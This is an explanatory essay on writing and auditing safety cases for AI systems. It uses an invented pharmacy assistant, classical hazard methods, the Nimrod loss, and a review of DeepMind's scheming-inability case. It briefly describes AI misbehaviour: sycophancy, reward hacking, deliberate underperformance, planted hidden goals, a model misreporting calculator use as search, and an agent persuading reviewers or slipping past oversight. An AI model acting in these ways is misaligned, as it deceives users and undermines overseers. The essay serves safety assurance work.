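# Safety cases for deployed AI systems whose failure modes cannot all be listed

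## Safety cases, hazards and failure modes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, aircraft and railways, often because a regulator will not license the system without one. Since 2024, AI developers have been adopting the practice for general-purpose models, which power chatbots and software agents and can be used for almost any task. Anyone writing a safety case must explain why the test results justify running the system. They normally do this by listing what could go wrong and showing that each hazard is under control, but nobody can complete such a list for an AI system.

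### Claim, argument and evidence

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, lists three ingredients of a safety case: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms more tightly. In that paper, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule for inferring the claim from those facts.

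An invented product shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about medicines. The assistant runs on a language model that the chain rents from an AI company. A very short safety case for it might run:

1. Claim: the assistant is acceptably safe for adults who ask about non-prescription medicines on the chain's website.
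2. Argument: it could seriously harm a customer by giving a wrong dose, by missing a dangerous combination of medicines, or by failing to send someone in an emergency to a doctor. If the chain controls all three, the claim in line 1 holds.
3. Sub-claim: fewer than 1 in 20,000 answers about doses reach a customer with a wrong figure.
4. Argument: a second program compares every dose with the manufacturer's leaflet and blocks any that differ. The test questions came from real customer emails, so the test results should carry over to the website.
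5. Evidence: pharmacists put 200,000 dose questions to the assistant. The model gave a wrong figure 200 times, and the checking program blocked 198 of them.
6. Scope: all this holds for the model version that the pharmacists tested, in English, with no access to medical records and no power to place orders.

A full case would repeat lines 3 to 5 for the combinations and the emergencies.

Writers tend to skip line 4. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find this fault in Goemans and colleagues' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which puts evidence directly under a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Without line 4, the pharmacy would have test results but no stated reason to think that customers will ask what the testers asked. Line 6 also matters because it covers scope, which Buhl and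 colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats as a separate component, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence.

### Hazards, failure modes and residual risk

A hazard is a state or event that could lead to harm, such as the pharmacy system showing a wrong dose to a customer who has no reason to doubt it. A failure mode is a particular way in which the system, or a part of it, goes wrong. Several failure modes can lead to the same hazard. For example, the model may confuse two products with similar names, or the checking program may hold last year's leaflet or pass a reply that has the right number but the wrong unit. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazards and their causes, and engineers have several established methods for it. Line 2 of the example summarizes the result of such a search.

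Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. According to Feakins and colleagues, engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. The chain could do this by having the assistant refuse every question about doses. If the chain wants to keep the feature, it has to reduce the risk, either by making wrong doses rarer with the checking program or by making them less harmful with a note that tells customers to confirm any dose with a pharmacist.

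Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place. Line 5 implies that about 1 in 100,000 dose questions still results in a customer seeing a wrong dose, or roughly ten a year if there are a million questions. The risk owner is the person or body that must accept this risk or pay for more protection. British safety regulation lets risk owners stop adding safeguards once the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of a further safeguard would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The estimate of ten a year covers only wrong doses, so it excludes any harm missing from line 2, however often that harm occurs.

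Operating limits define where the system may run, for which tasks and users, and under what conditions. Lines 1 and 6 set them for the assistant. Tight limits shorten the list of hazards. For example, an assistant that cannot place orders cannot order the wrong medicine.

### Who writes the case and who judges it

The developer builds the system and the operator runs it. An independent assessor reviews the safety case and does not answer to the people who wrote it. The regulator decides whether the system may legally run. In the example, the developer is the AI company and the operator is the pharmacy chain. Neither can write a good safety case alone, because the AI company knows how it trained the model and the chain knows its customers. Companies such as OpenAI and Google both develop and operate their own chatbots.

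Lee and colleagues describe the safety case as a shared artefact. Developers use it to show that they designed and tested with the risks in mind, regulators to check compliance before approval, and auditors to hold the owner to account from one version to the next. Buhl and colleagues sketch a simpler loop for use inside a company. A writer sends the case to a red team, which attacks it and then either returns it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. At the time of writing, Buhl and colleagues thought safety cases were most useful for such internal decisions, with outside review to come later.

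### From reactors to language models

Feakins and colleagues trace formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Britain introduced safety case regulations for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, and aviation and rail use safety cases as well. By 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows the argument as a diagram. In 2024 papers by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues applied the idea to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. That year the British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) also announced research on safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed.

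The companies then adopted safety cases in stages. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said that once a model reached a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, it would go on general release only after a corporate governance body had approved a safety case. That September the company extended such reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced machine-learning research abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the safety case as an input to the assessment of residual risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational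 north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the guidelines did not cover deployment. Two months later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI leave out much of the original method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one step among many. Developers of frontier AI tend to start their safety cases from a finished model and argue that it is safe because their tests turned up no problem. The criticism seems fair, and part of the gap in any AI hazard list surely comes from starting late. But starting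 earlier would not close the gap, because much of it comes from the way developers make these models.

### Why a model's failures resist listing

The designer of a water pump knows what each part is for, so an analyst can work out how each part might fail. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut, leak, or open late. The resulting list may still be incomplete, since people install pumps badly and misread gauges, but most of it comes from the design. Lee and colleagues describe the classical safety case as resting on conditions like these: a precise specification, components whose behaviour engineers understand, and a configuration that stays fixed until the next design change or certification. They acknowledge that older engineering has long dealt with probabilities, human operators and gradual drift, but they argue that AI changes where the uncertainty lies and when it appears.

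A language model has no full specification. Its developer trains it on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and its abilities emerge from the data and the scale of the training. A stuck valve departs from its design, but an odd answer from a model may not contradict any written requirement, so somebody has to judge whether it was a failure. A pharmacist can check an answer about a dose against the medicine's leaflet, but two pharmacists may disagree about whether a child's rash can wait until Monday. In such cases, developers often argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even where, as Lee and colleagues observe, nobody formally certified that baseline.

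The inputs are also open-ended. A pump takes in water, power and a switch setting, but the assistant takes in anything a customer can type. People will ask about their dogs, paste in whole laboratory reports, or tell it to play a doctor in a story. Some will attack it, for instance with prompt injection, which means planting text that the model treats as an instruction. Weaknesses of this sort show up only in use or in tests that closely resemble it. Even the 200,000 questions in line 5 were written to a pharmacist, and people may write differently to a machine.

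The system also changes over time. The same model behaves differently with other instructions, another set of documents to search, or new tools. If the chain later lets the assistant place orders, line 5 will no longer describe the product accurately. The AI company can also make line 5 inaccurate by updating the model without notice, whereas aircraft software stays frozen after certification. Google repeats the full capability assessment for a new version of one of its own models if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if that increase could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Because these conditions depend on increased capability, a version that was no more capable but failed in new ways could avoid reassessment under this rule.

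Developers also learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets thresholds for alerts intended to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. But a test finds only the abilities evaluators thought to look for and managed to draw out. The open problems that Buhl and colleagues list include whether evaluators elicit capabilities properly and whether future models might deliberately underperform. OpenAI concluded from a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that developers should not rely on sandboxing (confinement in a restricted computing environment) alone to contain highly capable models.

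*Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that developers of current systems could argue from inability: if a model is too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, it does not matter how many ways it can fail. This argument holds only while the model stays weak, and only for catastrophes that somebody has described. Google, for example, derives its critical levels from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, so its approach still depends on a list of paths. For more dangerous systems, *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes arguing that safeguards work or that the model will not use its capabilities for harm, but safeguards have failure modes of their own.

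### What an incomplete list is worth

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant which cold remedy she can take with her heart tablets, and adds that she feels well enough to stop the tablets. The assistant names a suitable remedy and congratulates her on her recovery. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. The dose is right, the combination is harmless and there is no emergency, so none of the three hazards in line 2 has occurred. The claim in line 1 can therefore be false even when every test result in line 5 is accurate.

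Lee and colleagues propose that the credibility of an AI safety case should depend on how well it adapts, and no longer on whether it was once exhaustive. Adapting the case would help later customers, after somebody had noticed the first customer affected by a failure. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, doubts that developers should write safety cases at all. He thinks writing them makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Buhl and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

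When the writers, assessor and regulator of a safety case all know that its list of hazards (line 2) is incomplete, the case's value depends on how many of the missing hazards a reviewer can find and on whether anyone can put a limit on the harm from the rest.

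## What hazard analysis finds and what it leaves out

The reason a hazard is missing from a safety case matters because better analysis could have caught only some omissions. Analysts may list a hazard and then misjudge it or leave it unresolved. They may miss one that a standard method would have found. Some hazards appear only once the system is in use. A system may also depend on something that the analysis never mentions.

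### Four kinds of omission

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded after escaped fuel reached a hot-air duct. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case already listed a fire at that duct as hazard H73, so a reviewer who checked only whether it was listed would have been satisfied. According to Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the loss, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left the entry "Open" and "Unclassified", and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the fleet later rated it "Tolerable".

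A standard method can find hazards that a company has missed in its own systems. Two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, tried a method called STPA (described below) on the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and Google estimated in hindsight that catching them at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents (Mylius, 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*).

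Other hazards appear only in operation. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes an uncrewed aircraft that has learned by trial and reward to avoid collisions, often by banking left. Another aircraft then appears head-on at short range. The rules of the air require both to bank right. The other aircraft's human pilot does so, but the uncrewed aircraft banks left, and they may collide. Nobody saw this behaviour when validating the software. An analyst who knew the rules might still have thought of it, and many hazards that seem unforeseeable beforehand look obvious afterwards, so this kind of omission is not clearly distinct from the previous one.

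A dependency is anything that a system or safeguard needs to work. The pharmacy's checking program needs current leaflets, which it might download every night from the manufacturers. If a manufacturer rearranges its website and the download stops, the program will keep comparing doses with old leaflets and will report no fault. The rented model is another dependency, and the AI company can update it without notice.

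The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", divides the problem more coarsely. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that this means whether a system is safe when it works as intended. Traditional analysis took that for granted and looked for failures. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting the system's use. They search for unknown ones by analysis and test driving until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

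In those terms, the Nimrod's hot duct was a known hazard, while Google's defects and the uncrewed aircraft's left turn were unknown ones. The standard's grid does not separate the hazard that a desk study would have found from the one that took flying hours to find. Dependencies also fit the grid badly. A stalled download could make several scenarios hazardous at once, and if an ordinary fault causes the stall, carmakers would treat it under a different standard, ISO 26262.

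### Working up from parts and down from accidents

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst lists the parts of a system and how each can fail, traces what each failure would do to the whole, and ranks the failures so that designers fix the worst first. In one row for the pharmacy, the part might be the leaflet store and the failure might be that its leaflets are out of date. The effect would be that the program passes a dose that the manufacturer has since lowered, and the fix would be to have the program refuse to answer if the leaflets are more than a day old.

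An FMEA has no row for a part that works properly but still causes harm. Smith and colleagues give the example of a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane. Its developers trained the software without examples of roadworks, where traces of old lane markings remain after crews remove them. The software finds such a trace, measures the distance to it accurately, and steers the car towards the neighbouring lane. It has made no error by the measure its developers used in training. Smith and colleagues therefore propose supplementing an FMEA with a second list of the ways a learned component can contribute to a hazard, including through accurate outputs. An FMEA also usually covers failures one at a time, so it can miss two failures that are dangerous only in combination.

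Fault tree analysis handles combinations. The analyst starts at the top with a hazard and asks what could cause it directly, then what could cause each of those causes, down to basic faults. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough. In the pharmacy example, a wrong dose reaches a customer if the model gives a wrong figure AND the checking program passes it. The pharmacists' test results give:

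P(wrong dose reaches customer) = 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Now suppose that the website sometimes displays an answer before the check has finished, and that 1 in 50,000 answers reaches a customer with a wrong dose as a result. An analyst who knew this would add a branch with an OR gate, and the total would rise to about 3 in 100,000. If nobody knows, the calculated rate stays at about a third of the true rate. The calculated rate is also misleading if a single cause can make both the model and the checking program fail under conditions that the test did not include.

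A worse limitation is that the analyst has to start at the top of the tree with a hazard that somebody has already named. When the assistant congratulated the woman on giving up her heart tablets, the danger did not come from a wrong dose, so no amount of work on the wrong-dose tree would have revealed it.

### Guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, might have done so. McDermid and colleagues call it exploratory because the team starts from what the designers intend and considers how events could deviate from that. The team takes one part of the system at a time, writes down what that part is meant to do, and applies a fixed list of guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "part of", "as well as" and "other than". For every deviation that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

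If the intention is "the assistant answers the customer's question about a medicine", "part of" suggests that it answers one question and overlooks another in the same message. "Late" suggests that it puts the advice to call an ambulance below three paragraphs about side effects. "As well as" suggests that it comments on something the customer mentioned but did not ask about, as happened with the heart tablets. The pharmacy could therefore have found that hazard with a method engineers have used for decades.

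Guide words work less well on language than on pipes. In a pipe, "more" can mean more flow, pressure or heat, and the team can go through them all in an afternoon. For a chatbot, "other than" covers every wrong reply it could give. The guide word only prompts the team, and what they think of depends on who takes part. A pharmacist who serves at the counter has probably met patients who stop their tablets when they feel better, but a software engineer may not have.

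### STPA on an assistant that can act

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, and her colleague John Thomas. In her lecture *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson argues that traditional analysis no longer gives engineers the information they need to prevent losses in complex systems that rely on software. She wants them to focus less on making parts reliable and more on constraining how the whole system behaves. STPA therefore treats an accident as a failure of control, where the controller may be a program, a person or a department.

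The method has four steps, which are easiest to follow with an example. Suppose that the pharmacy chain now lets its assistant place orders.

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is that a customer comes to harm. The hazard is that a customer has the wrong medicine, too much of one, or none of one she needs. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint: the assistant must not bring any of these about.
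2. Draw the control structure. The customer instructs the assistant. The assistant sends the command "place order" to the ordering system, which replies with an order number. A pharmacist sees a queue of orders and can hold any of them before dispatch.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA has a set list of possibilities, which the table below applies to "place order".
4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur. STPA calls the answers loss scenarios.

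| How a command can be unsafe | "Place order" in the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The assistant tells the customer that it has ordered her medicine but never sends the order |
| The controller gives it and causes a hazard | The assistant sends an order that the system has already accepted |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The assistant orders before the customer has said what else she takes |
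| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The assistant keeps a monthly order running after the customer has cancelled it |

One loss scenario for the duplicate order begins when a customer asks for a large pack of painkillers. The ordering system accepts the order but, on a busy evening, takes 40 seconds to reply, which its specification allows. The assistant has instructions to make sure every order goes through, so after 30 seconds it submits the order again. The pharmacist sees two ordinary orders some distance apart in the queue and releases both.

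Every part worked as designed, so an FMEA could easily miss the problem. In STPA terms, the assistant had a faulty process model because it treated a slow reply as a rejected order. Given this scenario, the assistant should check whether the system already has the order before retrying, and the pharmacist's screen should group orders by customer.

In step 3 of STPA, analysts ask questions only about the controllers and commands they drew in step 2, so they miss anything the diagram leaves out. If the customer's teenage son uses her account, they will not consider him unless someone has added him to the diagram. Analysts also need another source for the hazards in step 1, because STPA does not supply them. The results are qualitative, so the chain cannot learn from them how often duplicate orders will occur.

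### What STPA surfaced in a frontier AI case

AI companies' published safety frameworks mention identifying hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but Mylius found no systematic method in them. To see what such a method would add, he applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, an AI agent does research inside an AI company while automated monitors and human reviewers watch for attempts to leak the company's secrets. Mylius started from a list of 18 hazards, concentrated on one, and traced four unsafe commands to their possible causes.

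Some of the causes were technical. For instance, a bug might stop a command from clearing the agent's memory, and the system had no step to confirm that the memory was empty. Others had little to do with software. The agent might persuade a human reviewer to pass work they would normally reject. Staff might detect a leak but delay the shutdown because the company was racing to finish a project, or because research managers could overrule the people responsible for security. Tests of the model alone would not reveal the risk of such a delay.

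The exercise is weak evidence that STPA beats other methods. The sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was not hard. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have led him to the same causes. He proposes a better test, in which one or two people at an AI company would analyse a real system with STPA, compare their results with the hazards the company had already listed, and track the cost.

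Developers may object that STPA is slow, subjective and unfamiliar to their staff. Mylius replies that a team can start with the most serious losses, that system safety practitioners can learn the method in a few weeks, and that expert judgement may be the best tool available where data are scarce. He also thinks language models could do part of the work, because STPA breaks it into small steps that people can check. He claims that a case built on STPA can give confidence that it has missed no cause, but it can do so only for causes that act through the controllers in the diagram.

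### Finding behaviours by testing

FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA all begin with people describing a system. Testers can also run a language model many times and see what it does. Human red teams have long worked this way, and they find behaviours that nobody had listed. McDermid and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, in which testers who read the model's written reasoning found new examples of reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend.

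Automated auditing agents do this at a larger scale. A tester gives one model a broad instruction, such as to look for ways the pharmacy's assistant might mislead people about their medicines. That model plays hundreds of customers and follows up on any reply that looks odd. A second model scores the conversations, and people read the worst of them. In 2025 Anthropic tested such agents on models its researchers had planted faults in. A single agent usually failed to identify a hidden goal. Pooling results from many runs raised the success rate, but it stayed below half.

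In replay, developers remove personal details from past conversations, feed the customers' messages to a new model before its release, and compare its replies with the originals. OpenAI reported in late 2025 that replay had exposed an unexpected behavior in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator but presented the result as if it had searched for it.

An auditing agent can try things that no customer has tried yet, but the customers it invents may not write like real ones. Replay uses real customers' messages, but only past ones, so it could not have revealed the risk of duplicate orders to the pharmacy before the assistant was able to place orders. Both techniques need a judge, human or automatic, that recognises a bad reply. A judge looking for wrong doses might well pass the conversation about the heart tablets as friendly and accurate. Tests can find hazards missing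 from the list, but they cannot show that the list is complete, even if many in a row find nothing.

### The completeness argument

Many safety cases nevertheless rely on a complete list. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The team used a sound method of hazard analysis.
2. The method finds every hazard that matters.
3. The team has controlled every hazard it found.
4. Therefore the system is safe.

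The conclusion follows if lines 2 and 3 are true. Line 1 makes line 2 believable, but writers tend to leave line 2 out because it sounds immodest. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) repeats a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly about diagrams which claim that "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to a log for details. Kelly complained that the details are rarely so tidy. The word "identified" is equally suspect, because it limits the claim to the hazards on the list, and writers drop that limit when they conclude that the system is safe.

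The Nimrod is the usual test of this argument. In *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, Haddon-Cave traced the fire to three design changes. The makers fitted the hot-air duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in about 1989, after which fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees. Regulations required a safety case for military aircraft from September 2002, and BAE Systems, the Ministry's team and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, worked on the Nimrod's between 2001 and 2005.

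BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but at handover meetings in 2004 it gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ approved the case without having read any of BAE's reports. That November a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". Hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, knew that the safety case existed, and no operator or engineer there had contributed to it. The case also failed to deal with the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started. Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

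Line 2 was false if finding a hazard includes seeing how it could kill people. In the narrowest sense, the analysis had found the hot duct, because it was on the list. But nobody had assessed it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most probably came from an overflow during refuelling, and he says a competent safety case would have caught that danger too. George Baber, who led the Ministry's team, told the coroner that placing fuel couplings beside a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", according to Army Technology.

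Lines 1 and 3 were also false, and more plainly so. Haddon-Cave believed that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the accident. The Nimrod is therefore strong evidence of what a careless analysis misses, but only weak evidence of what a careful one would miss. For AI systems, the argument against line 2 is based instead on their open-ended inputs and on the abilities that developers discover only after training.

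An honest writer can drop line 2 and claim less. Haddon-Cave endorsed advice from Kelly and his colleague John McDermid that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled and point out where more work is needed, because no system is absolutely safe. He also wanted the Ministry to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", an idea the Ministry considered and rejected, according to Feakins and colleagues. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA, still uses the old name in its manual on air system safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, which has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

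### Leveson's objection and the replies

Leveson (2011) objects to more than careless work. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She worries that confirmation bias will lead people who set out to show that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this first among her objections and notes that they closely match Haddon-Cave's. He had complained that military safety cases were "self-fulfilling" and that people wrote them to show that a platform was safe when they should have asked why it might not be.

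The bias may also affect the people who check the case. In a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that a regulator who reads a safety case adopts its writers' way of thinking and stops acting as an adversary. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias. *Probative Blindness* names the result, in which safety work raises confidence by more than it adds to anybody's knowledge of real problems.

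Peter Ladkin, who took part in the same discussion, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf do not also suffer badly from confirmation bias. His question suggests that the problem is not unique to safety cases, but that does not make it smaller. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, say that some of the criticism rests on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

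Peter Wilkinson, who helped to develop Britain's offshore safety case regime, accepts it too in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, but answers that this is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge every case so hard. He also thinks that Leveson relies too heavily on the Nimrod, and that she gives no source for her claim that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. He counters that claim with a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety case rules improve the identification of hazards, partly because some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. However, Vectra was reviewing literature on perceived benefits, and both Leveson and Wilkinson acknowledge that rigorous studies are scarce.

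The best reply to Leveson is that people can attack and repair a written argument. A reviewer of the completeness argument can ask what supports line 2 and name a hazard that the method would miss. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. The writers must then answer it, add the hazard or weaken the claim. A reviewer given only test results would first have to guess the writers' reasoning. STPA suits this kind of review because its users look for ways a system could become unsafe, and Mylius suggests using it to check the coverage of existing safety cases.

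Kelly observed that a safety case needs one person with the skill to build it and another with the skill to challenge its assumptions, and that the second is too often missing. BAE's reports on the Nimrod listed its open hazards, but QinetiQ signed off without reading the reports.

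## Auditing a safety case for missing hazards

A safety case shows a reviewer only what its writers included, so the reviewer needs a way to raise doubts that the text does not suggest. Aviation gives some guidance on where to look. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to an earlier step, when engineers decide whether those requirements deal with every hazard. They also warn against drawing the system's boundary so narrowly that the analysis covers the algorithm but leaves out the people and services around it.

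### Defeaters and how engineers close them

A defeater is a specific doubt which, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. "The testing may be inadequate" is too vague to be one, since nobody could say what would settle it. The pharmacy chain claims that fewer than 1 in 20,000 answers about doses reach a customer with a wrong figure. A reviewer could attack that in three places:

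- **The claim.** Last week's website logs show three wrong doses in 10,000 answers. Engineers call this a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the claim false.
- **The evidence.** The pharmacists who marked the test answers used the same out-of-date leaflets as the checking program, so they passed some wrong doses as right. This is an undermining defeater.
- **The inference.** Each test question named one medicine, but customers often ask about three at once. Every test result may be accurate and still reveal little about the website. This is an undercutting defeater.

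A missing hazard is often an undercutting defeater. The conversation about the heart tablets, for example, gives a reason to doubt that controlling the three hazards is enough to make the assistant safe.

Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, builds the whole case out of defeaters, or reasons for doubting a claim. The writers list the doubts about each claim and then give evidence that removes them one at a time. They express confidence as a count, such as two doubts removed out of three, and do not treat it as a probability. This is a weakness for an auditor because the total includes only the doubts somebody thought of, and a team that thinks of few can quickly remove them all.

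Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby devised, keeps the usual claims, arguments and evidence and attaches each defeater to the part it challenges. The writers can answer a defeater, change the case, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt if they have assessed its risk. They have finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Each step in the argument also needs a "side-warrant", a written reason why the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them. For the pharmacy, the writers would have to state why the three hazards are the only ones, so that a reviewer could challenge their reason.

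A reviewer can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system has not been shown to be safe. For the pharmacy, it might argue that the assistant comments on things customers mention in passing, that nobody tested those comments, and that some of them concern stopping a prescribed medicine. The reviewer does not have to prove that anyone will be harmed. A counter-case makes the writers address what the reviewer's doubts have in common, whereas with a list of twenty separate doubts they could deal with the easy ones and feel they had made progress.

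### Reading the argument or rebuilding the hazards

One way to audit a safety case is to test each step of the argument as written. This takes fairly little effort and reveals undefined terms and evidence that does not support its claim. But the reviewer is then following the writers' reasoning, which, according to Leveson, is how regulators come to think like the people they regulate.

An auditor can instead set the safety case aside and work out independently how the system could cause harm before reading the developer's hazard log. For example, the pharmacy's auditor might spend two days with the counter staff and identify twelve ways the AI assistant could hurt someone. If nine are in the hazard log, the other three are candidate omissions. This method takes longer and requires knowledge of the system that the developer may not want to share.

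Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues audited a real case and recommend in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that reviewers do both. They want each reviewer to do the reconstruction alone before the group discusses anything, so that neither the developer nor a confident colleague sets the agenda.

### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The argument was roughly this:

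1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two abilities. One is stealth to match the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how its developers test and watch it.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

DeepMind argued that a model would need stealth because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, and a model under similar oversight would have to be as good at hiding as those employees.

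Six reviewers, from a taskforce at the organisation Arcadia Impact, City St George's, University of London, and the nonprofit SaferAI, each gave about a day a week for three months, or some four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They worked in this order:

1. They read up on safety cases and Assurance 2.0.
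2. Each reviewer read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down doubts.
3. The team checked the scope, purpose and logic of the case.
4. They drew a model of the system as staff would use it.
5. They brainstormed ways it could cause severe harm and worked out four of these pathways in detail.
6. Working in parallel, they weighed the test evidence, read the cited literature and looked for counterexamples.
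7. They drafted counter-cases and developed the three most promising.

By step 5 everybody had read DeepMind's own account of the threats, so the pathways were not a blind reconstruction.

Much of what Barrett and colleagues found missing was basic description. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the researchers set a threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to DeepMind's staff or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The researchers' model of the deployed system had eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, but DeepMind had tested only the language model.

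The pathways mattered more, because some led to severe harm without either of the two abilities. In one scenario, the agent needs only the ability to write code. An engineer gives it access to systems close to live services. The agent changes some settings, the change passes the automatic checks, and a colleague approves it. Later, an ordinary variation in load sets off a cascade of failures across Google Cloud, taking down payment processors and hospitals that depend on it.

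DeepMind's top-level claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, so it would not be enough to answer that this is an accident and the case was about scheming. The reviewers understood the breadth to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm however the model behaved. They recommended either narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other pathways. Narrowing the claim would repair the document, but Google would still need to address the risk from the coding agent elsewhere.

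### The premise about stealth

The reviewers gave counterexamples to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Both disasters happened without any skilled concealment, because staff had access to a system with enormous reach and the ordinary checks failed.

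Knight Capital's loss is less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it supports their argument less than they suggest. CrowdStrike's loss is enough, since one counterexample refutes a claim that something "cannot" happen. DeepMind might object that a saboteur, unlike someone who makes a mistake, has to know in advance which small change will do such damage. That seems a fair point about how likely such sabotage is, but a saboteur who did know would have needed no more stealth than the people who made the mistake.

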